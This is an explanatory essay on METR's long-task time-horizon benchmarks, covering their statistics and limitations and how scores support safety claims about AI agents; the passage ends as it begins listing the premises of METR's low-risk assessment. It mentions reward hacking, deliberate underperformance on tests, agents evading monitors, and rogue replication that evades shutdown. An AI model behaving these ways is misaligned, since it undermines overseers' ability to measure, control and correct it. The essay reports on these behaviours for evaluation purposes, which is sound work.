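# From long-task benchmark scores to safety claims about AI agents

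## What long-task benchmarks measure and what safety claims say

Long-task benchmarks test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on work that takes a skilled person hours, days or weeks. Most of that work is programming or close to it, such as fixing a fault in a software library or rebuilding a program from its documentation. Some of the best-known benchmarks come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR summarises a system's results as a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time.

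AI companies, governments and outside researchers use these scores as evidence for different claims about safety. Some argue from a modest score that a system is too weak to do serious harm. Others argue from a rising score that systems will soon be strong enough to do such harm, and still others argue from a high score that people can safely leave a system to work alone. These arguments rest on different premises, so an error in the score can invalidate one without affecting another.

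### One task, from instructions to score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and described some of the tasks used to measure it. One task, which takes a human expert about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program that tests trading decisions against past data. The new version should keep all the program's functions and ideally run thirty times faster. This is done by writing custom CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor.

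METR builds such a task from written instructions, starter resources (such as code, data and documentation) and a scoring function. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used a suite of about 170 tasks, and the shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to turn that text into action. A scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, manages how much of the past record it sees, and controls when the run stops. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with a scaffold and can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns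 the output, including any error messages, and the model writes the next command. On the trading program, an agent might read the code, time it, write a first kernel, find that it crashes, and try again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up its allowance.

An automatic grader, which is a program, then checks what the agent has produced and returns a score between 0 and 1. Where quality is a matter of degree, METR sets a threshold, normally the same target it gave to the people it timed, and counts anything below it as a failure. If the threshold for the trading program is the thirtyfold speed-up, an agent that makes it twenty-five times faster gets the same mark as one that does nothing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, describes six independent runs per task. Software and staff then check the results for reward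 hacking, meaning passing scores that an agent got by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task.

Some benchmarks set much bigger tasks. In *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, the agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and try its own version against a set of visible tests. About a third of the tests used for grading are hidden, so that the agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

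Automatic grading makes thousands of runs practical, but it limits a suite to tasks that code can grade. David Rein, a METR researcher, pointed out in AXRP's podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that it is hard to write code that grades the quality of fiction. Software is easier to check, which is one reason suites contain so many software tasks.

### Four meanings of "long"

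One MirrorCode target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Even the best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the rule that every test must pass, though Epoch AI regards them as near-perfect. Whether this was a long task depends on the unit used to measure it, such as human working time or the model's running time.

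The weeks refer to how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to do the task. People often misread time horizons because they use this unit. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer steps.

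The 14 hours are the agent's clock time, which METR does not report because it varies with the speed of the computers running the model. Clock time still matters a lot for supervision. By Epoch AI's estimate, assuming a 40-hour week, each hour of the gotree run replaced between 6 and 49 hours of human work. A supervisor who checked once an hour would have had between most of a day's and more than a week's worth of human work to review each time.

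A third unit is the number of actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it requires. Rein told AXRP that the number of actions comes close to what METR wants to capture but is harder to pin down than human time. One agent may use a single command for work that takes another agent thirty.

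The last measure is tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI allows each attempt on its public MirrorCode leaderboard ten billion tokens and seven days. An attempt may use many tokens because the task is hard or only because the model is wordy. Chen and colleagues also observe that a task with many steps doesn't require a model that can take in a lot of text at once, because a scaffold can summarise the earlier steps and discard the rest.

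METR also does not measure a task's length by adding up the time for independent problems. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of many hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

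### Why capability scores came to matter

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a plan for what they will do as their models acquire dangerous abilities. These plans consist largely of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer takes stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of capability. A company might promise, for instance, to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can significantly help novices make and use biological or nuclear weapons.

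In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write that new laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly require frameworks of this kind. They also cite a 2025 count by METR, in which nine of twelve published policies contained capability thresholds.

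The wording of some thresholds leads straight to long tasks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level for cyber risk at a model that can, among other things, automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". An attack on a defended network takes many steps, each of which depends on the last, so a test of long tasks looks like relevant evidence. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 instead put the threshold at help with high-impact attacks that is sufficient to add expected harm "at severe scale", and no task score can settle that alone. Anterola and colleagues write the harm to be expected each year from one kind of attack as

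E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success does. A benchmark score bears most directly on P. The number of attempts depends also on who can get hold of the model and what they want.

Still, developers can obtain a capability score before release, which is a great practical advantage. METR chose its subject matter with this pre-release use in mind, because the scenarios that worry it most depend on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research.

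### Four kinds of safety claim

Four kinds of claim recur when people argue from scores to safety.

- An inability claim is that a system cannot do some dangerous thing. Example: "This model cannot break into a defended company network from start to finish, even without its safety training."
- A danger claim is that a system can do some dangerous thing, or soon will be able to. Example: "The next version of this model will be able to break into such a network unaided."
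- A failure-rate claim is that serious errors or unauthorised acts by a system in use are rarer than a stated rate. Example: "In this bank, the agent changes a customer's record without permission in fewer than one session in 100,000."
- A safeguard claim is that something would prevent or contain the harm if the system erred or misbehaved. Example: "If the agent tried to send customer data out of the bank, the monitor would block the transfer."

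Three of these claims closely resemble arguments in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which explains how a developer could build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper compares the AI system to a robber and gives reasons why he will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), he may be in jail (control, which corresponds to a safeguard claim), or he may not be someone who steals (trustworthiness). A failure-rate claim covers more than trustworthiness because it includes honest mistakes, and its author must commit to a number.

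The inability claim has the most developed form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, lays out the steps for arguing this about cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways harm could occur, derives proxy tasks that are safe to test from each, sets the test conditions, and only then brings in the results. The score supports the claim only if the earlier steps hold.

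### What an error in the score does to each claim

Suppose a lenient grader passes some broken work, making scores ten percentage points too high. A developer has decided that a model that solves fewer than 70% of a suite of cyber tasks is too weak to attack a defended network. Its model scores 60%, but the true figure is 50%. The inability claim still holds, by a wider margin than the developer thought, so the error was a cautious one.

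If the model had scored 75%, its true figure would have been 65%. The same ten-point gap would then make the danger claim a false alarm, and the company would take precautions it did not yet need.

Another company might cite a score of 98% on office tasks as evidence that its agent gets only 2% of jobs wrong. If the true failure rate is 12%, the agent fails six times as often as the company claims, and the score is falsely reassuring. Because failures are a small share of jobs, a modest error in the score can make the claimed failure rate far too low.

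A score that understates an agent's ability makes a failure-rate claim look pessimistic, but for an inability claim this error is dangerous and hard to rule out. Scores most often understate ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not find the prompts, tools or budget that would have brought out the model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform, but a failed attempt may mean only that nobody prompted it in the right way, or that the model deliberately underperformed. They recommend training the model on the proxy tasks to bring out hidden ability, and leaving a margin of safety between what it can do and what would be dangerous.

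*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. That is why several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Such a statement is weaker than a danger claim, but a developer who makes it cannot rely on an inability claim.

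The effect of an overstated score on a safeguard claim depends on whose ability the score describes. If the score overstates how well an agent could evade a monitor, the developer will be more careful. If the monitor is itself an AI model and the score overstates how well it spots misconduct, the developer will trust a monitor that misses some misconduct.

One score can contain errors in both directions. METR thinks its human completion times are probably longer than experts would need on a project they knew, which lengthens the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues put only limited effort into elicitation, which shortens it. So calling a horizon "conservative" means little without naming the claim it is meant to support.

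### Ability, conduct and the world outside the test

Even an exact score would measure only capability, which is what an agent can do when given a task. It would not measure propensity, which is what the agent tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, including biases and personality-like traits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it.

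A test can establish that an agent knows how to switch off a server's activity log. The eight-hour speed-up task offers almost no evidence about the agent's propensity to do so, for example when the log has filled the disk and is holding up its job. That task scores only the finished program, so an agent that read private files along the way could get the same score as one that kept to its own folder. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs measures of outcome, such as task success, with measures of process, such as how often an agent breaks a constraint.

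Inability and danger claims, as defined here, concern only capability. A failure-rate claim depends on both capability and propensity, since an agent can do damage through incompetence or by overstepping its instructions. Someone making a safeguard claim can assume the worst about propensity instead of gathering evidence on it. Clymer and colleagues do this in their control arguments, where they assume that some models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

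All four claims also need external validity, which means that a result holds outside the test, but what this requires depends on the claim. Evaluators cannot safely let a model try to survive and copy itself across the internet, so they use proxies. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, having the model open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. An inability claim requires that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task. That is fairly plausible here, since a model that cannot open an account will struggle to earn money online. A danger claim requires that a model that passes the proxy would also succeed at the real task, which is less plausible because opening an account is a very small part of running a business. A failure-rate claim needs the closest match between test and use. The test has to reproduce the mix of jobs, tools, users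 and permissions that the agent will meet in use, because a change in any of them can change how often it fails.

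## How the time horizon is calculated and how precise it is

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs an agent on each task several times and records how often it succeeds. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long each task takes people. Kwa and colleagues found that this length strongly predicts whether an agent succeeds. They suggest that agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any one of them.

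### Timing the people

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR reports that they have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

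METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. One very slow person therefore has less influence on the result. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, that ordinary averages would come out about 25% higher.

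Leaving out failures also shortens the recorded times. If a fourth person gives up on the same task after ten hours, that attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than two hours, but it isn't counted. Kwa defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

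### Fitting the curve

The agent makes several independent attempts at each task, usually six or eight, and METR marks each one as a pass or a fail. Some tasks belong to families of closely related tasks, and METR gives these less weight. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, according to Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), another note for METR. In a family of sixteen, each task has a quarter of the weight of a standalone task, so the whole family counts as four tasks.

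METR then fits this equation to the agent's results:

logit p = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is a task's human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success on it. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so it is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The term log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task length doubles. A larger a means a more capable agent, and a larger b means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Each model gets its own a and b, which are the values that make its observed passes and failures most probable.

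METR's first time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, were 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. The logit is 0 at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%, and there are log₂(162/30), or about 2.43, doublings between 30 and 162 minutes. So b is 1.39/2.43, or about 0.57, and a is about 4.2. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On tasks of 5 hours 24 minutes, twice the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is 36%.

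If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate p is

h × 2^(−logit(p)/b)

which gives the following lengths for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Success rate | Horizon from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 4.5 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

METR has since listed this model's 50% horizon as 173 minutes, which changes these figures only slightly.

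The 99% horizon of 36 seconds in the last row comes from extending a curve that two numbers fully determine. It should not count as a measurement, because nobody tested the model on hundreds of tasks of that length. METR does not publish 99% horizons because an accurate one would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort a 99% horizon far more than one at a lower success rate. If 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and Kwa points out that the method would then put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

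The curve also fits poorly at the short end. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few such failures flatten the entire curve. To test the effect, Barry changed every attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

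The 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. Kwa notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. He would prefer a more flexible curve but thinks the suite has too few tasks to support one.

### Common misreadings

METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and horizons differ greatly between domains. This is one reason a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour jobs. People often read it that way, and they also mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can run. Even within the suite, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always succeeds on half of them or that it succeeds half the time on each one.

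METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across all 26 models they studied. If attempts at a task were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rates, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but in the data 83% were. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

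An agent can still fail often on tasks shorter than its horizon, so it is also a misreading to assume that people can safely delegate all of them. The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicts failure about 31% of the time on one-hour tasks, which are well below its horizon. Kwa says that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

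The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right about the headline number, and the 80% version only partly answers his objection, since a tool that fails one time in five is still unreliable for most purposes.

The human comparison is also limited to contractors who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

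### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR announced that it had moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, graders had errors, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

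Estimated horizons for the same models shifted when the task suite changed. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, a rise of 55%, while one version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a fall of 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance differences between runs. The new estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were so wide that this is weak evidence of stable estimates.

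METR calculates those intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new suite of tasks. It picks task families at random from the existing suite, allowing repeats, then does the same for tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve, repeats the process many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The old suite had given 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The additional long tasks helped narrow the interval, but its upper limit was still more than twice the estimate.

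Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month and used up most of that gain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of its time horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval extends so far upwards because the suite is saturated, meaning that it has too few tasks that are hard enough for the model. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the upper limit. The lower limit is much more certain because hundreds of attempts at shorter tasks support it. An inability claim depends on the upper limit, so this uncertainty makes such a claim harder to support.

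In its February 2026 progress report, METR called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at roughly 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The result is evidence that Mythos Preview's horizon is well beyond a few hours, but almost no evidence about whether it is 16 hours or 60.

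Marcus thinks the alarm over saturation is misplaced because the suite still has plenty of room to measure horizons at higher success rates. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as about 4 hours, and TH1.1 contains many tasks longer than that. But the 80% figure depends on the slope of the curve, which depends partly on the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Using the 80% horizon avoids the missing upper limit but makes the result more sensitive to the choice of curve.

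### Choices in the analysis

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The software had been penalising steep curves, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. For weak models, it moves the point towards shorter tasks. Barry reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models.

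The penalty was an error, but Barry then tried changes he considers as reasonable as METR's own choices. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the edge of the suite, where assumptions have the most influence.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
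| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Nearly all of the drop from removing public tasks comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. On four of those five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Training on the tasks could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. A handful of tasks can therefore shift a horizon by several hours even if the developer has not trained on them.

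The noise correction adjusts for errors in the human times. By Barry's estimate, 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks whose length METR has overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite than tasks it has underestimated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

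To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He estimated that without the noise, Opus 4.6's horizon would be roughly 25% to 40% shorter, but he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Other corrections raise the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's published intervals include none of these effects, because the bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact.

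All of Barry's variations still fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the choice of tasks remains a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics. Anyone who quotes the horizon should also quote the interval, and treat its width as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### The November 2026 suite

METR responded to saturation by building a new suite, TH2, with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from it on 20 November. METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse.

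Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026). The report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working week is around 40 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1, so that older suite could not have shown this result.

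Longer tasks raise the ceiling but make human times harder to obtain. To time four experts on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the four might fail. In January, when "long" meant eight hours, METR had measured times for fewer than one in six of its long tasks. It relies more on estimates as tasks get longer, and if estimates for week-long tasks are no better than those Barry examined, a task that METR puts at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors on single tasks partly average out across a suite, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would bias the horizon of every strong model.

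### Whether equal doublings are equal progress

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The equation similarly assumes that each doubling of task length lowers an agent's odds of success by the same factor.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the equation with a flexible function of log₂(t) and fitted its shape to the data. The fuller of their two versions also gives each task its own difficulty, inferred from which models solve it. Examiners use the same approach, item response theory, to estimate how hard exam questions are from pupils' answers.

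The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means that METR's 25-minute tasks are, on average, barely harder for an AI agent than its 3-minute tasks. An agent that can do the shorter tasks needs only a small improvement to do the longer ones, and that improvement will raise its time horizon sharply. Raising the horizon tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

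Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they were just fitting noise by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families, fitting their curves to the rest, and predicting the results on those they had set aside. Both of their versions did better than a METR-style curve on all twelve accuracy measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

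This mostly changes the interpretation of past results. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 looks steep on METR's chart, but the actual improvement may have been quite small. The same problem could affect longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily past 30 hours. If difficulty is also roughly flat across week-long tasks, a modest improvement will raise time horizons sharply.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also uses a statistical model to give each AI model an ability score that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The horizons may be a better measure of relative ability on this suite than of the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

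Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has meaningful units. He contrasts these measures with temperature, which has an interval scale, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks and time horizons, he says, measure something related to capability, but the relation may vary along the scale. A small gain on a benchmark could therefore reflect a large gain in capability, or a large gain on a benchmark a small one.

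Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, so rankings are roughly reliable. But a ranking does not show how much better the model is, so it cannot be used to determine whether progress is speeding up.

Nguyen and Fithian's flat region is a concrete case of the stretching that Lewis describes. Their ability scores correct it only in a limited sense. One extra point of ability always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given task by the same factor, so the steps are equal by construction. Lewis doubts that equal steps in the odds on METR's software tasks are equal steps in capability, and further analysis of the same tasks cannot settle that question. His argument counts against concluding from a doubled horizon that a model is twice as capable or twice as dangerous. It does not affect a plain statement about tasks, such as "This model now succeeds half the time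 on tasks that take people twelve hours," which can be true or false without any scale of general capability.

### The people behind the human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks even the plain statement is unreliable. He criticises the tasks as contrived, but his stronger criticism is of the timings. He writes that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and was less open about this than about the tasks. If those people are unrepresentative, "tasks that take people twelve hours" has no clear meaning.

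METR accepts many of the facts behind this criticism. Its own description of the contractors shows that they are an educated and fairly narrow group. Kwa accepts that most timed tasks have few human attempts, and adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He says that choices about whom to time and how to average the results could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He responds that the paper's main result was how fast horizons grow, not the exact horizon of any one model, and that errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less.

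The arithmetic supports him in the simplest case. If METR's people all took twice as long as the right comparison group, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the growth rate. Lee's figures give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the times for short tasks are right but those for long tasks are twice what they should be, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 6 hours. There were then only 6.5 doublings, one every 5.4 months, so the doubling time is about 15% longer.

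Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

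METR can also point to similar exponential trends in other domains. In a reply to critics of his article in Transformer, Witkin argues that these trends are not independent support because many of the human times behind them are annotators' guesses, the tasks have similar problems of realism, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. He is right that agreement between measurements with the same faults proves little. But to extend his criticism of the human sample to the trend, he would need to show that the faults grow or shrink with task length.

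### Rankings and trends

Comparisons between models are more reliable than a single model's horizon, because every model faces the same tasks and is measured against the same human times. If METR overestimates the length of a task, it does so for every model. Kwa says this makes the error on a comparison somewhat smaller, but he still sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's chart, and Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better but that nobody could say by how much.

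The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons METR calculates it from. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the human times. Doubling times are more sensitive to which tasks are in the suite and to the starting date, as the estimates in METR's January announcement show.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
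| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns agree in the first row partly because METR did not retest the earliest models and used their old horizons in both. In the other rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new suite, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is nearly the same as the original suite's figure for models since 2024, so it does not by itself indicate a further acceleration. It is consistent with the view that horizons on software tasks have been doubling every three to five months in recent years, faster than the seven months METR first reported.

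Extrapolating that trend requires an extra assumption about its shape. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 data. The models fit past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its forecasting model had a setting for how much easier each successive doubling becomes, with little data to determine its value. In January 2026, changing that setting alone could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

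## An argument from a time horizon to low risk

METR has itself extrapolated the trend to support a safety claim, though only six months ahead and only for OpenAI's models, in its reports on GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Together, the reports are the clearest published example of an inference from a time horizon to low risk. METR's conclusion was an inability claim about models that OpenAI might have by the following spring.

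In August, METR judged that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had considered. Development counted as incremental if the gain in capability was no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, and if the model's architecture and access to tools did not change in ways that mattered for risk. METR later saw a risk of circularity in this definition, because the next models would be safe provided they were not much more capable, but how capable they would be was the open question. In November, METR therefore used calendar time instead, asking what OpenAI's models could do within six months.

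### The two threats

METR assessed two threats, which it regards as likely precursors of any takeover by AI systems.

- **AI research automation:** AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be with no AI help, or otherwise set off a very rapid rise in capabilities.
- **Rogue replication:** AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep them, and evade attempts to shut them down.

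Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so testing the current model is not enough. METR tried to put an upper limit on how capable the next models could be.

The November report's conclusion of "low risk" covered only two routes to harm. The report did not cover misuse, biological weapons, persuasion or the model's alignment. METR also left out sabotage of an AI company by its own models, which it had assessed for GPT-5, because a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer.

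### From under three hours to a worst case of thirteen

METR first checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the trend, and judged that it did because the model's time horizon fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then ran a bootstrap like the one behind its confidence intervals. For each simulated sample, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the past growth rate for OpenAI's models, then projected the horizon forward at that rate. It started the projection 60 days before the evaluation because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. At a doubling time of four months, the earlier start raises the forecast by about 40%.

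For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR called this a worst-case estimate, but the projections assume that growth continues at roughly past rates, and one in forty of them was still higher. METR thought most other extrapolation methods would give an upper limit below 20 hours, and argued that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either threat.

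### Seven premises

To get from the measured horizon to low risk, METR needed all of the following.

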